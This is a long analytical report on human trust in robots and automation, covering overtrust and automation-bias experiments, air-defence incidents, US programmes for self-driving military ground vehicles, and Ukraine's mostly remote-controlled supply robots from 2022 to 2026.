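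*Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) found that participants judged a simulated robot's reliability before they had enough evidence to be confident. Even a robot that works 70% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of succeeding five times in a row. To be 95% sure that a robot works at least 95% of the time, an operator would have to see 59 successes without a failure. People can't see that many in an hour-long experiment, but Bryan Bymer's Navy team, which had 500 calls in about six months, could have done so in three weeks by using a function on every call.

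### Losing contact with two real robots

A lost communications link was one of the most familiar faults for bomb disposal crews. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) staged one in the experiment reported in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*. In December 2023 they recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter to search a large room in Bristol with two wheeled robots. The participants pretended to check a building for gas leaks after a fire by scanning codes that stood for valves. For half of the codes, they had to call a robot over to help.

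Experimenters secretly drove the robots. For half of the participants, they cut communication for three minutes. The participant's tablet warned of a possible communications problem, and the robots continued along their own routes and did not respond to calls.

After the search, the people who had lost contact with the robots trusted them significantly less than those who hadn't, even though the robots had started responding again. The groups had only 11 people each, and most participants had never worked with a robot. Still, this is one of the few experiments with several real mobile robots, and the fault was realistic. The robots also kept moving while out of contact, as a PackBot does during retro-traverse.

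Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, draw on this experiment to argue that trust can shift gradually with the distance to the robot or with how much the person knows about the situation, as well as when something breaks. They add that the amount of trust a team needs also changes, since a robot good enough to search a room may not be good enough for a morally difficult decision.

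### Following a robot in an emergency

Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech ran the best-known experiment on trusting a robot too much, in an office building filled with artificial smoke (*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2016). A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, taking half of them on a detour through the wrong room. While the participant was in the meeting room, the smoke alarm went off. Outside the door, the robot was pointing toward an unfamiliar exit instead of the marked one the participant had come in through.

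All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had entered.

This is strong evidence that people can follow a robot shortly after watching it fail, but weaker evidence of how common that is. If about 13 people saw the bad performance and none of them refused, the true rate of refusal could still be as high as about 20%. Participants also knew they were in a university study and may have assumed the researchers wouldn't lead them into a fire. They had little time to think, as would a soldier under fire, but the soldier would usually know the robot better.

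An earlier study by two of the same researchers, Robinette and Wagner's *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015), had suggested the opposite. A robot guided people in a navigation task, which was followed by a second round. A single failure in the first round caused a significant loss of trust. One possible reason for the difference is that this study was a computer simulation, while the later robot was physically present. Rezaei Khavas cites experiments in which people were more willing to obey a robot in the same room than one on a screen, even when its instructions made no sense.

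In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found both too much trust in an automated aid and too little. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and judged whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. The aid also indicated whether a soldier was present.

The students at first assumed that the aid was reliable. Once they had seen it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was a good aid. If the researchers explained why it might make mistakes, the students trusted and relied on it more, including when this wasn't warranted.

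The task resembles one that a military robot's software might do, such as outlining a possible shell beside a road. But the students risked nothing by being wrong, and they had no time to learn which kinds of slide the aid got wrong.

### Automation bias and the Patriot

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey tried to explain such errors in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments. They argue that complacency and automation bias both come largely from how people divide their attention. An operator with several tasks looks less often at the ones the machine is handling. If the machine also gives advice, the operator may stop looking for evidence against that advice, or look at the evidence without taking it in.

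Experts make these mistakes as well as beginners. According to the review, practice doesn't cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. A more reliable machine can make both problems worse, because people have less reason to keep checking it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a later review, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People may still make fewer mistakes overall with the better aid, because it is wrong less often.

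Outside the laboratory, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute both incidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft, and partly to an organisational habit of leaving the automated settings on.

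The Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the system to reclassify it.

The crew made an error of commission, but it would be unfair to blame it on carelessness. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so the absence of a friendly signal seemed to confirm what the Patriot was showing. The crew were also doing what their army had taught them. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute such errors to the organisation, rather than to an individual operator's bias, when its procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants.

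Disbelieving a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Neither case involved a ground robot. Air defence crews judge symbols on a screen and may have only a minute to decide, whereas a bomb disposal team can often send the robot back for another look. Among ground robots, the closest comparison is an armed robot whose software picks out targets.

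### Nine countries and West Point

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a plane belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

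People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers in response to its advice. With other factors held constant, their predicted chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. Participants who had done well during practice were also less likely to change their answers.

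Switching isn't always bias, because the advice was sometimes right. Many participants could also hardly do the task. The average score was 2.65 out of 5 practice planes, and guessing would have given 2.5. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to follow an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who follows AI advice than about who relies on it too much.

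In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they focused on the easier planes, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice planes identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
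| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The shares in the second row look small partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates of following it, adjusted for other differences, were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, as people with calibrated trust should.

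The figure of about 45% for rejecting correct advice is probably misleading. With five easy planes per participant and AI advice on four-ninths of them, the design would produce about 1,560 trials for the public and 524 for the cadets. The published totals are 1,592 and 516, so they seem to include nearly every easy trial with AI advice. In many of those trials, the participant would already have answered correctly and the AI would have agreed, so keeping that answer wasn't a rejection of the advice.

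The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that military education caused the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but selection for the academy could explain some of it. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it three years later. If training did help, that would count against Parasuraman and Manzey's view that training can't prevent automation bias.

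The cadets were the participants most like soldiers, but their task was very different from operating a robot. They looked at still pictures in a survey and received a bonus of 0.1% of their course points for taking part. The test also couldn't detect errors of omission, such as missing a tripwire that the software hadn't flagged.

### What matters most for trust in robots

Peter Hancock and colleagues combined the results of earlier experiments in *A meta-analysis of factors affecting trust in human-robot interaction* (2011). They found 29 studies, of which 10 were suitable for analyzing correlations and 11 for analyzing experimental effects. They sorted the influences on trust into those belonging to the robot, the person and the environment.

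The robot, especially its performance, had the most influence on trust. The environment had a moderate influence, and there was little evidence that characteristics of the person made a difference. Across all factors, the average correlation with trust was 0.26, so a typical factor accounted for about 7% of the variation in trust. The average experimental effect was larger, at 0.71 standard deviations, which means that the average person in the more favourable condition trusts the robot more than about three-quarters of the people in the other condition.

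Hancock's ranking may fit people who watch a robot better than people who operate one, which could explain why it seems to contradict Desai's finding that people's own actions matter more than the robot's performance. A meta-analysis can only compare influences that earlier researchers measured, and many of those researchers changed something about the robot and recorded what people thought of it. Desai's participants could take control, so they had their own actions to judge.

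Hancock and colleagues found little evidence about personal characteristics in 2011, which left open whether those characteristics affected trust. When they repeated the analysis with more studies in 2021, they found significant influences in all three categories, including the person. Violette and colleagues cite a further update from 2023 for the link between how reliable a robot seems and how trustworthy people think it is.

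Much of this evidence comes from questionnaires given after the interaction, which record trust at a single moment. Rezaei Khavas points out that researchers mostly measure trust this way. Desai and colleagues had shown in 2013 that such questionnaires can miss changes in trust during the interaction, and combining many of them in a meta-analysis doesn't recover those changes.

### Obedient volunteers and frustrated crews

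Robinette's participants followed a robot that had just lost its way. Bomb disposal crews depended on their robots every day, but complained that the machines lost their communication links, got stuck and spun in circles. These observations don't establish that laboratory volunteers trust robots too much or that soldiers trust them too little.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we compare only what people did. The crews complained about their robots but kept sending them, and Desai's busiest drivers likewise handed control to a robot they didn't trust much. People in the evacuation experiment might also have complained a lot if they had used that robot for four months.

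Experience explains some of the remaining difference between volunteers and crews. Volunteers spend an hour with a robot and have to guess what it can do, often assuming at first that it works, while crews learn its abilities over hundreds of jobs and have to deal with the consequences each time it gets stuck.

The failures also differed in how easy they were to notice. A crew could hardly miss a robot driving into a wall or a screen going black, but a person can't tell that a guide is pointing to the wrong exit unless they know the building. Violette's viewers lost more confidence when the arm fumbled the bottle than when it smoothly threw away the wrong object, and some didn't notice that the object was wrong.

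The crews' scepticism might not protect them from automation bias, because they had learned it from radios, batteries and tracks, which usually fail visibly.

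## Vehicles that drive themselves part of the way, 2001 to 2026

In the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. DARPA cited the goal as one reason for devoting its first Grand Challenge, a prize competition, to vehicles that drive themselves. But the goal as DARPA quoted it, from the Senate's bill, was only for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a tank with nobody aboard and a soldier steering it by radio would have counted.

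The Army still fell well short of its target. Its acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said the target had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. The thousands of bomb disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan didn't count toward it because they weren't combat vehicles.

Lockheed Martin developed the MULE, a 2.5-ton six-wheeled vehicle, for Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan to re-equip its brigades. One version would have carried about a ton of equipment, another would have cleared mines, and a third would have carried weapons that soldiers operated remotely. In 2002, engineers at NREC, who were helping Boeing with an early prototype, thought an armed vehicle could be in service by 2008. The Army cancelled the first two versions in December 2009 and the armed one in July 2011.

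Israel put a self-driving vehicle into service much earlier, on an easier route. In the late 2000s its army began patrolling the Gaza border with the Guardium, an unmanned buggy that could drive a programmed route while operators watched from a control room and took over when necessary. Its route could be planned in advance because it patrolled the same border repeatedly, while the American vehicles had to cross unprepared ground. The army later replaced the Guardium with unmanned pickup trucks.

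### Following a leader and driving to a point

Most of these later vehicles drive themselves in one of two ways. In the first, following, a person drives the lead vehicle and the others copy its route. Major Benjamin Hormann, who worked on the US Army's robotic trucks, told Army Times (2021) that the method is like Pac-Man. The lead truck drops a trail of electronic breadcrumbs, and the trucks behind pick them up, with computers working the steering, throttle and brakes to keep each truck on the trail.

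Using the leader's own track keeps small errors from adding up along the convoy. If each truck instead followed the one in front and cut a bend 20 centimetres tighter than that truck did, the ninth follower would be 1.8 metres off the leader's path, enough to put a wheel in a ditch.

The trucks also have to keep their distance. A loaded truck on a dirt road might take half a second to react and then slow by three metres per second every second. It would stop in about 26 metres from 40 kilometres an hour and 55 metres from 60. If the truck in front hit something and stopped dead, a 50-metre gap would be enough at the lower speed but not at the higher one. With 50-metre gaps and ten-metre trucks, the ninth follower reaches the same spot nearly 50 seconds after the leader at 40 kilometres an hour. Somebody may have stepped onto the track by then, so each follower needs its own sensors to detect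 obstacles.

In waypoint driving, the operator marks one or more points on a map and the software plans a route to them. A common method is to divide the ground into small squares and give each one a difficulty score based on how steep, rough or obstructed it looks. The software then takes the route with the lowest total score and revises it as the sensors collect more data.

The hard part is deciding what to do when the sensors can't assess an obstacle. Jeffrey Langhout, who directed the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, gave the example of a puddle in AFCEA's *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster*. His engineers had no sensor that could measure whether it was shallow or eight feet deep. If driving round a puddle takes ten minutes and pulling out a sunken vehicle takes three hours, going straight through saves time on average only when the chance of a deep puddle is below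 about 6%. Software that can't estimate the depth has to take the detour every time, risk driving through, or stop and leave the decision to the operator, who may not be able to judge the depth through a camera either.

| | Following | Waypoint driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the path | The driver of the lead vehicle | The operator picks the points, and the software picks the path between them |
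| Who judges the ground | The lead driver, by crossing it first | The software, from its sensors |
| What the person still does | Drives the lead vehicle and helps any follower that stops | Watches progress, answers when the robot is unsure and steers it out of trouble |

Following is therefore much the easier task for the software, because a human has already tried the puddle.

### Robot trucks that became ordinary trucks again

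Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan gave the Army a strong reason to take people out of supply trucks. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down 'leader-follower' robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023) dates the Army's demonstration programme, Expedient Leader Follower, to 2017. Robotic Research supplied the self-driving kits, and Oshkosh supplied the trucks.

In September 2020 the Army began fitting every truck in the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, with kits for following a crewed truck, for a yearlong trial. Army Times reported that a convoy typically had one crewed truck and nine followers. Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton (2021), in *The Future is now at JRTC*, put the number of followers at four, with nine as the goal for the 2030s. Ellen Johnson commanded the company, so the lower figure is probably right. With two soldiers in each crewed truck,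 a squad of ten trucks would expose 20 people to danger without the kits, four with four followers per crewed truck, and two with nine, or three if the lead vehicle also carried a gunner. The Army wanted the trucks to keep running while some of the drivers slept or guarded the convoy, and didn't intend to shrink its truck companies.

Army Times reported at least 2,000 "unmanned miles" over the previous few years, but the article also describes soldiers riding along while the robots drove. If an obstacle or an ambush blocked the way, a human driver could take over, steer around it and rejoin the route. Neither article reports how often that happened. The distance is also short for a company with 60 trucks. Even if a convoy with four followers drove each of the 2,000 miles, the average is only about 130 miles per truck.

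Army Times noted that the trucks wouldn't stop at a stop sign or turn left on their own, because they only did what the leader did. Johnson and colleagues were therefore generous in writing that the trucks had shown they could drive on any surface and in any conditions as if each had a full crew. One improvement that soldiers asked for, and received within 90 days, was grid lines on the camera picture for driving a truck by remote control, so at least some of them cared about the manual mode.

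The Army planned to activate four more companies in fiscal year 2023, bringing the number fully equipped to six. Instead, it closed the programme that year and paid the contractors to turn the robotic trucks back into ordinary ones. Officials wanted to buy self-driving systems from commercial firms rather than develop their own, and they opened a competition for kits that could drive in convoy, follow waypoints and accept remote control. The Army gave no sign that drivers had rejected the earlier kits.

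Two years later, the Army had narrowed the candidates for its new truck system to two companies, Carnegie Robotics and Forterra, according to OEM Off-Highway's *The Rise of Autonomous Convoy Vehicles*. Forterra is the new name of Robotic Research, which had made the discarded kits. The Army aimed to choose one winner by fiscal year 2026.

### A robot mule on a leash

The Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport (SMET) is a vehicle that carries gear for infantry soldiers. In the U.S. Army's *New SMET will take the load off Infantry Soldiers*, an officer said it had to carry 1,000 pounds for a squad of about nine. The article described four contenders designed to follow behind the soldiers.

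Soldiers who tried early versions were reluctant to let the vehicle drive itself. Massey (2016), in *Squad Mission Equipment Transport (SMET)*, summarized seven evaluations, including a two-month exercise at Fort Bliss with nearly a dozen vehicles from several makers. "They do not trust autonomy," Massey wrote of the soldiers, who wanted full, hands-on control in the first models.

Massey, who managed the SMET programme at HDT, one of the makers, was giving a personal view and gave no count of how many soldiers said this. But HDT had built and successfully tested its own follow-me kit, so it had little reason to claim falsely that customers didn't want one. The kit combined laser ranging with six pairs of cameras, satellite positioning, radio and motion sensors. The Army's testers had agreed that this combination would be enough for a safety certificate. The kit cost more than the vehicle.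 Massey recommended selling autonomy as an add-on because he expected electronics to become cheaper and better soon, while the vehicle would hardly change.

The soldiers also insisted that the controls should need very little attention, which is hard to reconcile with hands-on control because someone has to steer the vehicle over every rock. They found even the simple versions too distracting for a rifle squad and preferred to have two vehicles at the rear of each platoon. All the vehicles rolled over at some point. A remote operator can't feel the vehicle tilt, and these operators were young soldiers driving at night in night-vision goggles. Massey proposed a modest assist function that would slow the vehicle and warn the operator before it tipped.

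Many of the problems were unrelated to whether a person or a computer was driving. By the end of the Fort Bliss exercise, half the vehicles were breaking down on each mission. A hardened steel drive shaft snapped under load. The diesel models were audible 800 metres away, so they had to stop a kilometre short of the objective. Everyone still agreed that having the vehicles carry the load was valuable, because the troops arrived fresh.

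In a later six-month trial, two brigades tested 80 vehicles from four makers, according to the U.S. Army's *Small robotic mule, other unmanned ground systems on the horizon*. The Army picked the MUTT from General Dynamics, and Army Recognition's *General Dynamics delivers to US Army 16 S-MET Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport* (2022) reports the first deliveries. General Dynamics Land Systems' *S-MET* page calls the vehicle semi-autonomous. A soldier on foot leads it with a tether or drives it with a one-handed remote control. The page lists autonomous resupply among future capabilities.

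In 2025 Army Reserve researchers contacted every unit that had received a SMET and collected 80 responses, which they combined into 48 data sets, one per company. They asked which features soldiers found useful and how units used the vehicle. *Army Reserve researchers conduct comprehensive study to shape next generation robotic mule* (An, 2026) describes the method at length but does not report the answers. The full results may show whether infantrymen came to want more autonomy after using the vehicle.

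### Robotic combat vehicles

The Army tried again to build an unmanned fighting vehicle with its Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) program. It planned vehicles in three sizes, from under 10 tons to 30 tons, to scout ahead of crewed vehicles and guard their flanks. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) describes how those plans shrank.

Soldiers first tried the idea at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the summer of 2020. Two modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four robots built from old M113 troop carriers, according to Roque, in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*. Each robot probably needed at least one operator, since the Army hoped that better navigation software would eventually let one person control several.

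The software could drive a vehicle to a waypoint and avoid ditches on the way. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the effort, told reporters that the experiment was 100% successful because the Army had learned from it, but he admitted that some of the technology had not worked. The radio link reached a little over a kilometre on flat ground and much less in dense forest.

The soldiers' complaints were about what they couldn't sense. Someone controlling a robot from inside another vehicle doesn't notice when it is sinking into sand or leaning too far on a slope, as the driver of a Humvee would. Sergeant Matthew Morris wanted to be able to see downward when approaching a steep slope. Soldiers also wanted to hear the robot, in case it was making a noise that could give away its position. No soldier asked for less autonomy in the published comments, but the comments don't show how often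 operators let the robot drive itself.

Four years later the software still wasn't good enough. After testing it off-road in June 2024, an Army official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". Driving off-road is harder for a combat robot scouting ahead than for the leader-follower trucks, which were said to be able to drive on any surface, because the robot has no human driver's tracks to follow.

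The Army had been expected to choose Textron's Ripsaw 3, but halted the programme in May 2025, before signing the contract. Army sources told Breaking Defense that leaders had singled it out for cuts during a budget exercise because they didn't want to depend on one supplier or pay almost $3 million a vehicle. By August the Army had a successor with a price limit of $650,000 a vehicle, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*.

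### A missile launcher that may not drive itself

The Marine Corps put a large self-driving vehicle into service but kept its self-driving switched off. ROGUE-Fires is a light truck without a cab that carries two anti-ship missiles. Its original driving software came from the Army's leader-follower trucks, according to the U.S. Army's *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires*. Pentaleri (2024) reports in *3d Marine Littoral Regiment Receives NMESIS* that a regiment in Hawaii formally received the launcher system on 26 November 2024.

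Defense One's *Marines say they're 'leading the way' in battlefield autonomy* (2025) describes a vehicle that could drive itself, follow another vehicle or accept remote control. The Marine Corps had authorised only towing, remote control and driving by wire on base, so marines couldn't use the self-driving mode however much they trusted it. The Corps planned to authorise the vehicle-following mode in 2026. A spokeswoman, Morgan Blackstock, called the system "tele-operated, neither autonomous nor unmanned", because people controlled both the driving and the firing.

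Meanwhile, the Marine Corps gave Oshkosh a $29.9 million contract in January 2025 to fit newer self-driving technology to 48 launchers, at about $620,000 each, according to Shephard's *New ROGUE-Fires contract moves programme forward*. The technology came from Forterra. Two further contracts worth $92 million followed in May 2026 for an improved model that can drive itself without satellite positioning.

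The launchers went to the Philippines that spring for an exercise. Naval News' *The Philippines meets its NMESIS in Balikatan exercise* says that the launcher operates autonomously, and a staff sergeant there described it as an autonomous missile system. The article doesn't specify which driving modes the Marine Corps had authorised by then. Six marines operated a section of three vehicles: the launcher, a lead vehicle and a command vehicle. That averages two people per vehicle, as in an ordinary truck convoy, although nobody rides in the launcher. The critics' blog Compass Points, in *NMESIS Nonsense*, calls the mode in which the launcher follows a lead vehicle "unreliable at best" but offers no data.

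### Why open ground is hard, and what held fielding back

Military ground vehicles often have to drive without the painted lines, good satellite signal and engineered surface that a car has on a motorway. They also have to determine whether the thing in front of them is solid, which aircraft and boats rarely need to do. Tall grass, for example, can register as a wall on a laser sensor. Jason Scheib of the vehicle maker Rheinmetall told Defense One that the company's software has a setting for driving through tall grass, but that the operator has to know it is safe to do so. The difficult judgement is therefore left to the operator, and if they are wrong, the vehicle will drive into whatever the grass is hiding.

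Remote control is also unsafe on such ground. At a trade show in Washington, the Defense One reporter remotely drove a vehicle in Idaho, struggled to get it out of a ditch and steered too close to obstacles. The vehicle did fine when it found its own way between two points. This was a manufacturer's demonstration with a novice driver, but together with the infantry's rollovers, it suggests that soldiers who insist on manual control may be choosing the mode in which the vehicle crashes more often. Nobody has published the crash rates needed to tell.

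Independent testers haven't supplied the missing data. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) oversaw 173 systems in September 2025, but its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no chapter on ROGUE-Fires, SMET or the robotic trucks. Without a count of interventions per mile, a crew can learn how far to trust a vehicle only from experience, and few crews have much of it.

Distrust among soldiers explains only part of the slow progress. Such distrust is well documented only for the SMET, where the follow-me kit was also unaffordable. In the other American programmes, the decisions were made far above the operators and mostly for other reasons. The RCV ended because of its price and its dependence on one supplier, with immature software as a further handicap. The Army returned the trucks to normal because it changed its mind about who should develop the kits.

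Senior officers may have been wary too. General Eric Smith, the commandant of the Marine Corps, said at the same trade show that modernisation couldn't exist without autonomous platforms, but also that he would never let a Tesla drive him hands-free. Scheib said that units sometimes had three people looking after one vehicle when one person could run three vehicles. His view is unsurprising, since Rheinmetall sells control software. Three people is a lot for a cargo carrier that works, but may be about right for one that gets stuck every few miles.

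Tactics were another obstacle. Driverless trucks can't defend themselves, so soldiers had to guard them, and the company at Fort Polk was still working out how to use the trucks when the programme had less than two years left. Repeated restarts made the problem worse, because each new programme brought new vehicles or software to learn.

### Buying again in 2026

In June 2026 the Marine Corps awarded a production contract worth nearly $20 million, its first for vehicles that Seck (2026), in *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles*, calls fully autonomous. The vehicles will support air defence units, according to Williams (2026), in *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*. In April, Overland AI had announced that it had fitted its off-road driving system to a ROGUE-Fires prototype, for use where there is no radio contact or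 satellite signal. The company's statement, carried by ASDNews (2026), gives no test results.

European companies have a share of this market. The American arm of Germany's Rheinmetall won an Army contract for hybrid-powered supply vehicles, as Singsit (2026) reported in *American Rheinmetall to deliver hybrid‑powered UGVs to US Army*. The Marine Corps' experimental laboratory had already bought 13 vehicles from Rheinmetall that can follow a marine on foot and then retrace the path at the press of a button, much like a PackBot with retro-traverse. In November, *Renk, BAE Systems, Forterra team up on autonomous US Army AMPV* (Singsit, 2026) described a plan by Britain's BAE Systems, Forterra and the American branch of Germany's Renk to make one of the Army's newest armoured vehicles drive itself.

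Forterra says that it has delivered more than 250 autonomous systems to American defence programmes and that its vehicles have helped evacuate casualties in Ukraine. Much of the Army's own work was still experimental at the end of the year. *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, 2026) reported plans for trials at a camp in Minnesota.

The Army was also testing self-driving vehicles on easier ground. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) describes Army prizes of up to $30 million for commercial vehicles that could replace some of the Pentagon's 150,000 ordinary cars, vans and trucks. Five vehicles arrived at Fort Benning, Georgia, on 4 November. For the first few weeks, people would drive them around the base to build maps, following approved routes that avoid the airfield and the ammunition stores. The vehicles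 would then drive themselves with a safety driver on board.

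## Ground robots in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

By the time the US Army's test vehicles reached Fort Benning in November 2026, Ukrainian soldiers had been sending ground robots to the front hundreds of times a day for months. They steered nearly all the robots by remote control, as bomb disposal crews had done since 1972.

### From novelty to routine

Ukraine had few ground robots when Russia invaded in February 2022. Taras Ostapchuk, chief executive of Ratel Robotics, told RBC-Ukraine that the company, which now makes hundreds a month, developed its first at the end of 2023. It was essentially a platform that carried anti-tank mines to a target. Meduza (2025) reported that as late as February 2025 the defence minister confirmed the military was developing such machines.

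Drones created much of the demand for ground robots. Kyiv Post reported that by mid-2024 there were so many drones over the roads near the front that moving a wounded soldier in a vehicle with a driver was almost always dangerous and sometimes suicidal. Vehicles bringing supplies to the front faced the same problem. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how soldiers move loads from trucks to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally carry them on foot. Robots took over the last part of that journey.

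The official counts come from Ukraine's Defence Ministry and from UNITED24 Media, a government-run outlet. Citing the ministry, UNITED24 Media reported that the number of units using ground robots rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026. The August total in the table comes from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*.

| Period in 2026 | Missions | Average per day | Issuer |
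|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | over 24,500 | 272 | Defence Ministry |
| March alone | over 9,000 | 290 | Defence Ministry |
| 1 January to 20 August | over 100,000 | 431 | Defence Ministry |
| August alone | over 25,000 | 806 | UNITED24 Media |

Missions nearly tripled between March and August. American robots in Iraq went on 30,000 missions in all of 2006, and Ukrainian robots went on nearly as many in a single month. The Ukrainian government has an interest in showing that its robots work, and it isn't clear whether a mission counts if a drone destroys the robot on the way out. But the growth is easy to believe, because Ukraine ordered 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026.

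Ukraine's ground robots are used mostly for transport. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users, about 95% of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and only 2% are combat, according to Bidochko. The brigade's monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. At 200 kilograms a trip, 300 tons takes 1,500 trips. Ukraine averaged about 7,750 robot missions a month in January and February 2026, so the brigade may have accounted for nearly a fifth of them.

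National percentages are hard to trust. Small Wars Journal reports that ground robots handle roughly 80% of all front-line logistics. Bidochko reports up to 90% for one regiment, but also that heavy aerial drones bring almost all the food, ammunition and water to some of the most forward positions. The 80% figure more likely describes units with many robots than the whole front.

None of the mission counts includes the number of robots lost. Bidochko writes that mines, drones, gunfire, broken communication links and difficult terrain "frequently" destroy the robots. They are cheap enough for armies to lose many of them. Ostapchuk gives prices from $2,000 to $40,000, so even the most expensive robot costs less than a quarter of what the US Army paid for a Talon in 2007.

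### How crews steer them

A ground robot is harder to reach by radio than an aerial drone because its antenna is close to the ground. Over smooth, bare land, two antennas can be about 4.1 × (√a + √b) kilometres apart before the curve of the Earth blocks the signal, where a and b are their heights in metres. If the robot's antenna is one metre up and the operator's is four metres up, they would lose contact at about 12 kilometres. If a drone hovering at 100 metres relays the signal, the limit is about 45 kilometres. Hills and trees shorten both distances a lot, and Russian jammers shorten them further.

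Hills don't block satellite links such as Starlink, because the robot's antenna points at the sky. Some robots trail an optical fibre instead. The fibre is immune to jamming, but it can snag or break, and the robot can carry only a limited length.

The robot's camera is close to the ground and gives a poor view, so crews often fly a small drone above it. The drone shows the operator craters, bends and wrecks well before the robot reaches them, but it needs its own pilot and radio link. "To command a UGV, you need a crew," a source told The Kyiv Independent. Besides the driver and the pilot, somebody has to load and charge the robot, and repair it if it returns damaged.

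Loading the robots can be the most dangerous part of a mission for the crew. A DW reporter met one crew at midnight on the steppe near Kupiansk, hurriedly packing fuel and equipment onto several robots while Russian drones circled five kilometres away. The brigade sends robots to its positions every night. A pilot steered the first robot remotely on a journey planned to take two hours.

### The route that a laser had already measured

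In late 2026, a Ukrainian regiment and a robot manufacturer each announced a combat mission in which software did the driving. The mission by the regiment, Lava, an unmanned systems unit in the National Guard's Khartiia corps, is better documented. *На Харківському напрямку НРК вперше виконав місію під управлінням ШІ* (Обʼєктив, 28 October 2026) quotes the regiment's statement.

Lava first sent a special robot along the route to scan the ground with lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Software turned the scan into a 3D model. The supply robot then navigated by the model, while its cameras detected the road, the verges and any obstacles in real time. The operator could correct the track and set the speed for particular stretches, but didn't have to steer continuously.

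In this way the robot drove 93% of a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv sector, and the operator steered for the other 1.4 kilometres. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) gives the same figures from the unit and rounds up the autonomous distance in its headline. Neither article explains why the operator took over. If the handover was planned for a stretch known to be bad, the software did everything the regiment expected of it. The result is less impressive if the operator had to step in because the robot could not continue on its own.

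In late November, Mukhina (2026) described what appears to be the same drive in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, and added that the crew was free to watch for mines and Russian drones. The article's photograph shows a robot from another unit, the Argos company of the 2nd Shostka Regiment, so the article may describe a different drive.

Like the American robot trucks that follow a leader, Lava's supply robot takes a route that a vehicle has already driven. The trucks follow less than a minute behind, but Lava's robot may come hours or days after the scan. A shell can crater the road in that time, so the cameras have to detect whatever has changed.

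Scanning reduces steering on routes that a unit uses repeatedly. If a person steers the scanning robot over all 20 kilometres and then has to steer 1.4 kilometres of each delivery, a single delivery takes 21.4 kilometres of steering, slightly more than the 20 needed without a map. Ten deliveries take 34 kilometres instead of 200. But if shelling forces the unit to rescan before every run, scanning saves no steering.

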